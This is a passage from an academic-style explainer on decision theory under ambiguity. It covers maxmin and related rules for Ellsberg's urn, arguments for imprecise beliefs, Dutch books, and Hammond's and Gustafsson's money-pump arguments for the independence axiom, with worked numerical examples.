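Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived this rule from axioms. They kept completeness, transitivity and continuity but weakened independence, so that a preference between two bets has to survive mixing both with a third option only when that option gives the same result in every state. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. They proved that an agent satisfies their axioms exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected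 utility over some set of probability functions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine a unique closed, convex set of this kind. Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme in AI alignment, builds on the same rule.

The urn shows how a maxmin agent violates full independence. The agent prefers a bet on red, whose minimum expected utility is 1/3, to a bet on black, whose minimum is 0. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen bet or a bet on yellow. The mixture of red and yellow has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × (2/3 − λ), which falls to 1/6 if the urn has no yellow balls. The mixture of black and yellow has an expected utility of 1/2 × λ + 1/2 × (2/3 − λ) = 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The agent therefore prefers the second mixture, although independence requires it to prefer the first. The bets on black and yellow hedge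 each other, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object to the standard axiom because it does not account for hedging.

Many people find it too pessimistic to consider only the worst case. A rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected utilities, with weight α on the highest. With α = 1/4, "black" scores 1/6 and "not black" scores 1/2, so the agent still prefers the bets with known probabilities. It is indifferent at α = 1/2 and prefers the ambiguous bets above that. Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the lowest expected utility and the expected utility under the agent's best estimate of the probabilities, with weight ρ on the latter. If the best estimate is that black and yellow are equally likely, "black" scores ρ/3 and "not black" scores (1 + ρ)/3, so the agent prefers the bets with known probabilities whenever ρ is below 1. Ellsberg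 described people as acting as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they do not expect it.

The smooth model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses the whole set. The agent has a second layer of probabilities, μ, over the functions in the set, and scores an option f by

V(f) = Σ μ(π) × φ(EU_π(f)),

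where the sum runs over the functions π, EU_π(f) is the expected utility of f according to π, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the two layers collapse into one probability function and the agent maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies across the set. For example, suppose it thinks that the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root. "Black" then scores 1/2 × √0 + 1/2 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.41, below the √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 of "red". "Not black" scores about 0.79 and "not red" about 0.82.

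According to Klibanoff and colleagues, a key advantage of the model is that it separates how much ambiguity the agent faces (the set and μ) from how much the agent minds it (φ). *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* (Epstein 2010) uses two further thought experiments to dispute this separation. Klibanoff and colleagues replied that Epstein's examples pose no difficulty for it.

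Two other families of models overlap with maxmin or extend it. Choquet expected utility resembles Buchak's formula, but replaces her r(p) with a "capacity" v, which assigns each event a weight directly. An event never gets less weight than one it contains, but the weights needn't add up as probabilities do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which red has weight 1/3, black and yellow have 1/9 each, "not black" has 4/9 and "not red" has 2/3. The bets' scores equal these weights and produce the usual choices. A maxmin agent who is sure that the urn has between 10 and 50 black balls would give the bets the same scores. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that the two theories coincide when v is convex, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is never less than v(A) + v(B). Otherwise they can differ, and neither theory includes the other.

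Variational preferences include maxmin as a special case. The agent adds a penalty c(p) to the expected utility under each probability function p, and scores the option by the lowest total. In maxmin, the penalty is zero inside the agent's set of probability functions and infinite outside it. A gentler penalty lets the agent take far-fetched functions less seriously. In the urn example, a penalty of 3 × (λ − 1/3)² raises the score of "black" from 0 to 1/4 and the score of "not black" from 1/3 to 7/12, and the agent still makes the usual choices.

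All these rules give every option a score, so they satisfy completeness, and they accommodate the usual choices by violating independence.

### Rules that leave options unranked

An agent that follows the unanimity rule leaves two options unranked when each has the higher expected utility under some of the probability functions in its set. It therefore has no preference between "red" and "black", since "red" is better when λ is below 1/3 and "black" is better when λ is above it. The agent still has no preference after a dollar is added to the prize for "black", so it has a preferential gap. Its preferences still satisfy independence, because an option that has higher expected utility than another under every function still does after both are mixed in the same way with a third.

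The idea that some likelihoods can't be compared is older than Ellsberg's urn. In *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) trace it to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that someone setting out for a walk may find rain neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

An agent with gaps in its preferences still has to choose. Maximality, the rule associated with the statistician Peter Walley, permits an option unless a single alternative is better according to every function in the set. E-admissibility, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if at least one function ranks it at least as high as every alternative. The rules agree when there are only two options, and in the urn example both permit either bet in each pair. They therefore allow the choices people usually make but don't explain them. Levi adds a step that compares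 the options' minimum payoffs, but this step alone doesn't separate these bets, because each of them might pay nothing.

E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there is a third option. Suppose the agent may bet on black, bet on yellow or take a sure prize with a utility of 0.3. On every probability function in the set, at least one colour has a probability of 1/3 or more, so the sure prize never has the highest expected utility and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it because neither bet has a higher expected utility than the sure prize on every function. Maxmin requires it, since the expected utility of either bet could be as low as 0. If the agent can also toss a fair coin to decide between black and yellow, that option has an expected utility of 1/3 on every function, so all three rules reject the sure prize. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*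 (Troffaes 2007) compares these rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it for a proof that maximality permits whatever maxmin or E-admissibility selects.

| Rule | Choices in the urn | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Requires the usual choices | Independence |
| Hurwicz's rule | Requires them if the weight on the best case is below 1/2 | Independence |
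| Smooth model | Requires them if φ is concave and μ treats black and yellow alike | Independence |
| Choquet expected utility | Requires them for suitable capacities | Independence |
| Variational preferences | Requires them for suitable penalties | Independence |
| E-admissibility | Permits any choice | Completeness |
| Maximality | Permits any choice | Completeness |

An exploiter needs a different scheme for the agents in each half of the table. The exploiter has to make an agent that violates independence reverse its preferences partway through a gamble. If the agent instead has gaps in its preferences, the exploiter has to lead it through swaps between options it doesn't rank until it has something worse than it started with.

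### The case for imprecise beliefs

Suppose an agent has watched one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and has never seen a second coin tossed. If the agent uses exact probabilities, it will probably give each coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads next time. The philosopher James Joyce argues that this leaves out a difference in the weight of the evidence. On his view, the agent should represent its uncertainty about heads with exactly 1/2 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

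Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference between the coins appears in how the agent learns. If it starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, seeing a single head will raise its probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 for the second coin, but only to about 0.505 for the first. That represents the weight of the evidence well enough. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the first coin, because both bets have a 1/2 chance of winning on the next toss.

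Walley argued that when there is little information, no amount of reasoning will reveal a most probable hypothesis. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say what probability anyone should give to the next object being toothpaste.

Spreading one's belief evenly over the possibilities doesn't help, because the answer depends on how one describes them. Suppose all we know is that ice stays in a cloud for between one and two hours. If we spread our belief evenly over the time, the chance that the ice stays less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If we instead spread it evenly over the speed at which the ice falls, which is inversely proportional to the time, the chance is 2/3. The set of all probability functions over the possible times doesn't depend on which description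 we use.

Levi argued that a set of probability functions also represents conflicting opinions better than a single function does, and that one person can be torn between opinions just as a group can. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli gave a separate reason not to average such opinions: the average can lose something the experts agree on. Suppose two experts think two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities that both events happen are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. The average probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, both would happen with probability 1/4. Averaging therefore makes the events correlated, which neither expert believes. A set that contains only the two experts' probability functions avoids this. But Levi required a set to include every weighted average of its members,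 so the example conflicts with his version of the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

These arguments make a good case that exact probabilities are sometimes arbitrary. But they support representing beliefs with a set of probability functions better than they support any rule for acting on that set. An agent could accept all the arguments, follow E-admissibility, and still choose as an expected-utility maximizer would with one function from the set. Justifying the usual choices in the urn case also requires explaining why the agent should care about the worst case.

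### Does ignorance spread too easily?

The philosopher Roger White objects to imprecise beliefs themselves. In his example, someone takes a statement that the agent knows nothing about and writes whichever is true, the statement or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. This person then paints over the coin's own markings and tosses it. The coin lands with the statement facing up.

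The coin has landed heads if and only if the statement is true. Each function in the agent's set therefore changes its probability of heads from 1/2 to the probability it gives the statement. Since the agent is completely ignorant about the statement, its probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed face up, each function would have moved to one minus its probability for the statement, and the range would again be 0 to 1. So the agent knows before it looks that its exact probability will become completely vague whatever it sees. White thinks an agent who knows what it will believe later should believe it already.

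Defenders such as Joyce answer that what lands face up carries information about the coin for anyone who thinks the statement is either more likely or less likely to be true than false. The two possible results also leave the agent with different sets of probability functions, even though the range for heads is the same. After one result, the functions that give the statement a high probability also give heads a high probability, and after the other they give heads a low probability. This answer explains how the probabilities change, but it doesn't remove a disadvantage of imprecise beliefs. An expected-utility maximizer can always expect free information to leave it at least as well off, and examples like White's undermine this guarantee for agents with imprecise beliefs.

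Complete ignorance also prevents learning. If an agent's probability for a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1, it will still range from 0 to 1 after any evidence that both the hypothesis and its rival allow. A slightly narrower range avoids this problem. For example, evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false changes a range of 0.1 to 0.9 into one of about 0.53 to 0.99. Walley accepted that total ignorance is a useless starting point and recommended beliefs that come close to it. But the agent then has to choose the ends of the range, and that choice may be as arbitrary as choosing an exact probability.

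### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, argued in 1961 that ambiguity aversion cannot be sustained once the bets are presented differently. Let a fair coin decide which bet an agent gets. Under plan A, heads gives it "red" and tails gives it "not red". Under plan B, heads gives it "black" and tails gives it "not black". Someone with the usual preferences gets the bet they prefer from plan A however the coin lands. Yet the plans are equivalent, since each has exactly a 1/2 chance of winning whatever colour the ball is. A maxmin agent also values both plans at 1/2, so it has to reject the independence axiom, which says that preferring each part of a plan commits it to preferring the whole. Raiffa's example shows the appeal of independence, but someone who already rejects the axiom can accept every other step of the argument.

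The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the usual choices as a habit from ordinary life. People who offer bets on an urn with hidden contents often know something about it, or have filled it to suit themselves. An agent with exact probabilities who suspects this has good reason to avoid the ambiguous bet. If the urn isn't rigged, avoiding the bet is a mistake, and theorists don't need a new kind of rationality to justify it. This explanation fits less well when people can choose the winning colour, since whoever fills the urn would have to guess their choice. In a 1961 experiment with packs of cards, the economist William Fellner let his subjects pick the colour, and most still preferred the pack with known contents. But a habit can persist where it serves no purpose, so the experiment doesn't refute Al-Najjar and Weinstein.

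Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with them that most of the economic literature hasn't shown the usual choices to be rational, because it relaxes an axiom to allow those choices without justifying them. But he thinks ambiguity itself is real and shows up most directly as incomplete preferences. The difficulty for his view is that an agent with incomplete preferences must still act, so it might as well pick a probability function arbitrarily and maximize expected utility.

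Nehring answers with a version of Pascal's wager that has many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if none does. The faith therefore has a higher expected utility than a secular life only if its god has a probability above 5%. If there are more than 20 faiths and the evidence for all of them is alike, the agent can't give every god such a high probability. Anyone who picks a faith is then acting on the hope that its god exists, with no more reason to hope for that god than for any other. Choosing a faith at random doesn't help. With m faiths, a random choice has an expected utility of 20/m − 11 if one of the gods exists, which is below the −10 of a secular life when m exceeds 20. It is also worse than a secular life if no god exists.

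Nehring concludes that the agent should choose the secular life, and that in general it should make choices it can defend without arbitrarily favouring some probability functions in its set over others. He calls this robustness. Whether a choice is robust depends on the other options, so an agent may reject a faith when many are on offer but may adopt the same faith when it is the only one. Most theories of rational choice forbid this. Nehring regards ambiguity aversion as a "semi-rational" substitute that agents arrive at if they insist on consistency between menus and give up independence to get it. His example shows that an arbitrary choice of probabilities can be objectionable, but it relies on perfect symmetry between the gods, and few practical decisions are that symmetric.

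### Avoiding sure loss

The oldest exploitation argument about beliefs is the Dutch book, which requires only one round of bets. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the ball is red, another pays $1 if it is black, and a third pays $1 if it is yellow. In the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's version, the agent names one fair price for each ticket and must buy or sell at that price on request. An ambiguity-averse agent might name 33⅓ cents for red but only 25 cents each for black and yellow. A bookmaker could then buy one of each for 83⅓ cents in total. One ticket must win, so the agent would pay out $1 and lose 16⅔ cents whatever happens. De Finetti proved that the agent can avoid such losses only if its prices obey the laws of probability.

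The argument assumes that the agent has a single price at which it will both buy and sell. Walley let the agent have a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and refuse to trade in between. In the urn example, an agent that judges each trade by its worst case will pay up to 33⅓ cents for a red ticket and sell one for anything above that. It will pay nothing for a black or yellow ticket and won't sell either for less than 66⅔ cents. The bookmaker must therefore pay this agent at least $1.66⅔ for all three tickets, which together are guaranteed to return $1.

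An agent avoids sure loss, in Walley's sense, if no combination of bets it will accept loses money in every possible case. The agent meets this condition if there is at least one probability function under which every ticket's expected payoff lies between its buying and selling prices. Under that function, each purchase and each sale has an expected gain of zero or more, so any combination of them does too, whereas a combination that loses in every case would have a negative expected gain. Conversely, if there are finitely many outcomes and no such function exists, a bookmaker can find a combination that guarantees the agent a loss. The agent's prices must therefore be compatible with some probability function, but the agent can avoid sure loss without adopting that function as its beliefs.

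Some rules for ambiguity fail this test. An agent who follows Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the best case will pay up to 50 cents for a black ticket but will sell one for about 17 cents. A bookmaker can therefore sell the agent a ticket for 50 cents and buy it back for about 17. Maxmin agents are safe because each bet they accept has a non-negative expected value under every probability function in their set.

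The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that separate buying and selling prices may reflect caution instead of belief, since an agent with an exact probability in mind could still refuse all but very favourable bets. This is a fair point about measuring beliefs, but caution does not make an agent easier to exploit. Walley's condition applies only to bets that the agent would accept at one time, so it does not rule out exploitation of a maxmin agent, whose preferences may change after it learns something about the ball's colour. The condition also rules out only losses, and Elga has devised a pair of bets where an agent with imprecise beliefs may turn down a guaranteed gain.

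## How giving up independence can cost an agent money

An agent that violates independence may prefer A to B when choosing between them directly, but B to A when the option it chooses will be part of a larger gamble. An exploiter can profit by making one offer before chance settles part of the gamble and another afterwards.

### Paying to throw a switch

The version best known in AI alignment is Yudkowsky's. *The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2008) used prizes of $24,000 and $27,000, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses the rounder numbers below. Someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the prize depends on a switch, which starts at A. Setting A pays $1 million for certain, and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million.

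Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A fair coin will be tossed, and the agent gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the agent prefers the sure million and pays another penny to move the switch back. It would have been better off leaving the switch alone, which would have saved it two pennies on tails and one on heads.

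Not every agent that violates independence has these preferences. An REU maximizer with r(p) = p² never has them, because halving both probabilities divides both scores by four and leaves the ranking unchanged. But an agent with r(p) = p/(2 − p) has them if $5 million has 1.2 times the utility of $1 million. It scores the sure million at 1 and the 90% chance of $5 million at 0.98, but it scores the 50% chance of $1 million at 0.33 and the 45% chance of $5 million at 0.35.

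The scheme works only on an agent that treats each offer as the last. A commenter on *The Allais Paradox* pointed out that someone who expects to move the switch back after the toss has no reason to pay to move it before. They would leave the switch at A and keep both pennies. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent who doesn't act like an expected-utility maximizer always uses a dominated strategy, but his example shows this only for agents without foresight.

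An agent with foresight also loses money if the switch starts at B instead. Before the toss, the agent prefers this setting, but it knows that it will move the switch to A if the coin lands tails. So it will pay someone to lock the switch at B before the toss, although it could have left the switch there for free.

### Paying for protection from one's own choices

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump uses the same idea. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a gamble between Y and Z to a gamble between X and Z with the same odds. It starts with the gamble between Y and Z. It knows that if it gets Y, an exploiter will offer to exchange Y for X, and that it will accept. Unless it rules out the exchange now, it effectively has the gamble between X and Z, which it likes less. So it pays the exploiter to rule out the exchange.

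The agent from the Allais choices has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. This example also assumes that its utility is proportional to money up to $1 million. The agent holds $1 million. An exploiter will draw one of 100 tickets, numbered 1 to 100, and announce only whether the number is 11 or lower. If the number is higher, the agent keeps its $1 million. Otherwise, the exploiter will offer to exchange the $1 million for a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11. Before the draw, the agent may pay $9,000 to cancel it.

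The agent reasons backward. If the number is 11 or lower, the gamble is a 10/11 chance of $5 million. That scores about 1.65, while the million scores 1, so the agent would accept the exchange. If it declines to pay, it therefore has the mixed gamble from the Allais choices, which scores 0.9901. If it pays, it has $991,000 for certain, which scores 0.991, so it pays.

| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | REU before the draw |
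|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $9,000 | $991,000 | $991,000 | $991,000 | 0.991 |
| Decline to pay, accept the exchange | $0 | $5M | $1M | 0.9901 |
| Decline to pay, refuse the exchange | $1M | $1M | $1M | 1 |

Whichever ticket is drawn, the agent ends up with $9,000 less than if it had turned down both offers. It would have paid any amount below $9,900. The exploiter never has to provide the gamble, because the agent pays before the exchange comes up.

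The probabilities change, and the decision weights change with them, while the agent's tastes and risk function stay the same. Before the draw, a plan to accept the exchange lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million from 1 to 0.99, which reduces the decision weight on the first million by 0.0199. It raises the chance of $5 million from 0 to 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the weight on the other $4 million. Once the agent knows that the number is 11 or lower, accepting lowers the weight on the first million by about 0.17 and raises the weight on the other $4 million by about 0.83.

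An expected-utility maximizer never pays in this situation. If $5 million has more than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, it wants the exchange both before and after the draw. If the ratio is lower, it would refuse the exchange, so it has no reason to pay for protection against it.

The loss can be much larger than the 1% or less in this example. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the exploiter offers to exchange the million for an even chance of a prize with a utility of 4.1. The agent would accept the offer, since 0.5² × 4.1 = 1.025, which is more than the million's utility of 1. Before the toss, it therefore has a 3/4 chance of at least $1 million and a 1/4 chance of the larger prize, which it values at 0.5625 + 0.0625 × 3.1 ≈ 0.756. It would pay more than $240,000 to avoid this gamble.

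However, the ticket scheme works only if the million is certain. An agent with the uncertain prospects that Thoma and Weisberg described prefers the mixed gamble to the million, so it has no reason to pay.

### The same scheme with Ellsberg's urn

A maxmin agent can lose money in the same way. Suppose its utility equals its dollars, and it holds a bet that pays $100 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and will announce whether it is yellow. If it isn't, an exploiter will offer to swap the agent's bet for one that pays $100 if the ball is red. The agent may pay $30 before the announcement to rule out the swap.

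The agent has to work out which bet it will prefer if the ball isn't yellow. Suppose it updates every probability function in its set in the standard way, by setting the probability of yellow to 0 and scaling up the other two to add up to 1. If λ was the probability of black, then the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + λ) and the probability of black becomes λ/(1/3 + λ). Since λ can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red is now at least 1/3, but the probability of black could be 0. The agent would therefore exchange a bet on black for a bet on red.

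So if the agent declines to pay, it wins if the ball is red or yellow. In the worst case this has probability 1/3, which makes the bet worth $33.33. If it pays the $30, it has a known 2/3 chance of $100, which is worth $36.67 after subtracting the payment, so it pays.

| Plan | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $30 | −$30 | $70 | $70 | $36.67 |
| Decline to pay, accept the exchange | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 |
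| Decline to pay, refuse the exchange | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

The agent would pay up to $33.33, half of what its bet is worth. An agent that follows Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 1/4 on the best case would pay up to $16.67.

The reversal happens because the agent's worst case changes. Before the announcement, the exchange looks bad because all 60 of the other balls might be black. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, refusing the exchange looks bad because there might be no black balls at all. No single probability function justifies both judgments. An agent with one value of λ wants the exchange after the announcement only if λ is below 1/3, and then it already preferred the bet on red or yellow before the announcement.

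### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that agents that violate independence cannot avoid such conflicts. If an agent always carries out the plan it ranked highest at the start, and separability holds at every later choice, its preferences must satisfy independence.

Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, and chance leads to a choice between X and Y with probability p, and to Z otherwise. By separability, the agent chooses as it would if it had faced only this choice, so it picks X. At the start, its two plans amount to the lotteries pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z. It will carry out the plan to pick X, and it always carries out its highest-ranked plan, so it can't prefer the lottery with Y. Hammond also rules out indifference between the lotteries, because an indifferent agent would find both plans acceptable, including the one that requires it to pick Y when it prefers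 X.

*Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) includes an AI-written summary, which Hammond called very good, that lists the theorem's premises in plain language. Hammond's labels can confuse readers because he uses "consistency" for what other writers call separability or consequentialism. His "consequentialism" requires an agent to reach the same consequences in any two decision problems that make the same consequences available, whatever order the choices come in. He also assumes that the agent has a rule for every possible finite decision problem. These premises imply complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence, and adding a continuity premise implies expected utility.

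Hammond's theorem doesn't show that an agent must be able to compare every pair of options. He assumes that the agent always finds at least one option acceptable, and he treats two acceptable options as equally good. But an agent that can't compare two options and picks one arbitrarily would behave the same way as an agent that finds them equally good.

Hammond studies sequences of choices because people can usually change their minds. Many theorists reduce a long decision to a single choice of plan, as if the agent then had to stick to it. Hammond (1992) objects in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* that an agent who rejects expected utility may revise its plan later even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The agent with the million is an example, since it knew all along that the ticket number might be 11 or lower.

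*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) bases a newer version of the theorem on regret. Hammond takes an example from Savage, who used it to explain why he came to see his own Allais choices as an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Hammond is concerned with foreseeable mistakes like this one, not with bad luck. He proves that an agent can avoid them in every finite decision problem only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore whatever two options have in common. These conditions rule out the Allais choices and the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. But Hammond requires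 an agent to avoid such mistakes in each remaining part of a decision problem as well as in the whole, so someone who rejects separability can reject this requirement too.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, makes an argument of this kind without an exploiter or an offer to pay. In the ticket example, the agent can plan to keep its million, which scores 1, or to accept the exchange, which scores 0.9901. If it accepts, it follows the plan it likes less. If it refuses, it gives up a gamble that scores 1.65 for a million that scores 1. Either way, it acts against its own preferences.

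### From reversed preferences to the full axiom

The agents described so far reverse a strict preference. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires ruling out such reversals and also ruling out agents that prefer X to Y but are indifferent once both are mixed with Z.

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of independence with a deliberately implausible theory. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery's value is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or 0 if the result is negative. An agent that follows this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But it is indifferent between an even chance of a good or a cancelling outcome and an even chance of a neutral or a cancelling outcome, since both have a value of 0. Mixing two options with the same third option can therefore turn a strict preference into indifference, though it never reverses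 one. The agent's preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, yet it doesn't maximize expected utility.

Gustafsson exploits this kind of indifference by making X slightly worse, but still good enough that the agent prefers it to Y. Mixing the worsened X with Z gives a lottery that the agent likes less than the mixture of X and Z, and so less than the mixture of Y and Z. The agent now has a strict reversal, so the Independence Money Pump works on it.

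This step assumes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle under which making one possible outcome worse makes the whole lottery worse. In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that any argument of this type could establish completeness, though *Money-Pump Arguments* later offered one. REU and maxmin agents have complete and transitive preferences, so their defenders can't reject the argument by denying either assumption.

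### A pump for the Allais and Ellsberg choices

Someone can make the Allais choices and still be indifferent between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The ticket scheme wouldn't work on them, because they might refuse the exchange. Gustafsson therefore constructs another money pump that uses only the two preferences in the Allais choices.

A fair coin toss first determines which gamble the agent holds. On heads it gets an 11% chance of $1 million, and on tails it gets the mixed gamble. After the toss, an exploiter offers to replace that gamble for a $5,000 fee, with a 10% chance of $5 million on heads or a sure $1 million on tails. The agent with r(p) = p² accepts in both cases. If small losses also count in proportion to money, the 10% chance of $5 million scores about 0.015 after the fee, against 0.0121 for the 11% chance of $1 million. The sure $1 million scores 0.995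 after the fee, against 0.9901 for the mixed gamble.

Before the toss, however, the agent has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. The exchanges only add a $5,000 fee, which the agent knows it will pay however the coin lands. So if the exploiter offers before the toss to go away for $4,000, the agent pays, although it could have had the same lottery for free by refusing every offer.

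The argument relies on a dominance premise. Suppose we can pair the outcomes of two lotteries so that the outcomes in each pair are equally likely and differ only in that the first lottery's outcome includes less money. The premise is that a rational agent then prefers the second lottery. Gustafsson argues that even a cautious agent should accept this, because for every bad result the second lottery might give, the first might give a worse one with the same probability. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle, stochastic dominance. The premise doesn't assume that the Allais choices are wrong, since neither violates it.

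The pump also works on an agent that makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, using Raiffa's coin-toss argument to take its money. On heads the agent gets the bet on "not black", and on tails it gets the bet on "black". After the toss, the exploiter charges $30 to exchange "not black" for "not red", or "black" for "red". A maxmin agent accepts either exchange. After the fee, "not red" is worth $36.67, against $33.33 for "not black", and "red" is worth $3.33, against nothing for "black". Before the toss, as in Raiffa's example, the agent's chance of $100 is 1/2 with or without the exchanges. The gamble is therefore worth $50 to it without the exchanges and $20 with them, so it will pay $25 at the start to avoid them.

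In the earlier scheme, a defender of maxmin agents could object to the way the agent updated its set of probabilities when it learned that the ball wasn't yellow. That objection doesn't apply here, because the agent learns only how a fair coin landed. The result gives no information about the urn, so the agent's set of probabilities stays the same.

### Which premises can a defender deny?

Gustafsson needs the following premises to show that these preferences are irrational.

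| Premise | What it requires | Can a defender of REU or maxmin deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least while it has made no irrational choice | Not usefully, since simpler schemes exploit agents without foresight |
| Willingness to pay | An agent that prefers one option to another would give up some small amount to get it | No, given ordinary utilities for money and a risk function without jumps |
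| Dominance (for the Allais and Ellsberg pump) | The agent prefers a lottery to an otherwise identical one that pays less in every case | No, because both theories imply it |
| Possibility | An agent could face these offers | Hardly, since they need only a coin or some tickets and a trader |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay for something one could keep by refusing every offer | Perhaps |
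| One case is enough | Preferences that force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational everywhere | Perhaps |
| Separability | A choice depends only on what can still happen | Yes, and this is the usual reply |

The foresight premise is weaker than it looks, because in each of these schemes the agent pays at the start and the trading then ends. Gustafsson therefore doesn't have to assume that agents stay rational, or keep trusting themselves to be rational, after they have made an irrational choice.

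A defender who denies unexploitability can argue that the $9,000 was worth paying, because the agent knew that it would accept the exchange and so keeping the full million was never a real possibility. Gustafsson discusses this reply for cyclic preferences, and agrees that it is rational for an agent with such preferences to pay. But he is criticizing the preferences, not the payment, and the preferences are the only reason the agent can't count on itself to refuse the exchange. This seems right as far as it goes, because nothing outside the agent prevents it from refusing. The defender can still answer that the example shows that the preferences are costly in some situations, and that a cost isn't the same as irrationality.

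That answer invites a challenge to the premise that one case is enough. Without limits, this premise might imply that expected-utility maximizers are irrational too. Suppose someone endlessly offers an agent a little more money, but will take it all back and charge a fee if the agent never stops accepting. Whenever the agent stops, it would have done better to stop one offer later. In the 2020 paper, Gustafsson suggests limiting his principles to situations with finitely many options. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he argues instead that an agent with foresight won't accept every offer, and so won't end up paying the fee. The agent still has to pass up a sure gain, which he accepts can't count as a sign of irrationality. Both answers protect expected utility, but they also mean that an agent can be rational and still do worse than it might have done.

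Most defenders of the rival theories deny separability. When the agent with the million learns that its ticket number is 11 or lower, separability requires it to ignore what tickets 12 to 100 would have paid and accept the gamble. An agent that rejects separability can still take those payoffs into account. It preferred a sure million to the mixed gamble at the start, and accepting the exchange now would amount to having chosen the mixed gamble. So it refuses, and because it knows beforehand that it will refuse, it doesn't pay the $9,000 either. A maxmin agent can keep its bet on black or yellow in the same way. This approach is called resolute choice, and Gustafsson's main objection to it is that the agent would act against what it prefers at the moment it chooses.

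## Planning ahead: three ways to choose over time

The agent with the million can foresee its own change of mind. Before the draw it wants to end up with a sure $1 million, but if its ticket number turns out to be 11 or lower, it will want the gamble instead. The economist Robert Strotz described a similar conflict in the 1950s, in consumers who plan their spending for years ahead and later abandon the plan although nothing unexpected has happened. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells a simpler case from Hammond. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become an addict. Once they have started, though, they will prefer to carry on. What they do depends on how they plan:

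- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. It starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. It never starts.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out even where it would now choose otherwise. It takes the drug for a while and stops.

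The resolute chooser gets the result it wanted most, but few people would trust themselves to follow that plan. The agent with the million has an easier task, since it only has to turn down an offer.

### The ticket scheme played three ways

The exploiter will offer the exchange if the number drawn is 11 or lower, unless the agent pays $9,000 before the draw to cancel it. The agent's risk function is still r(p) = p².

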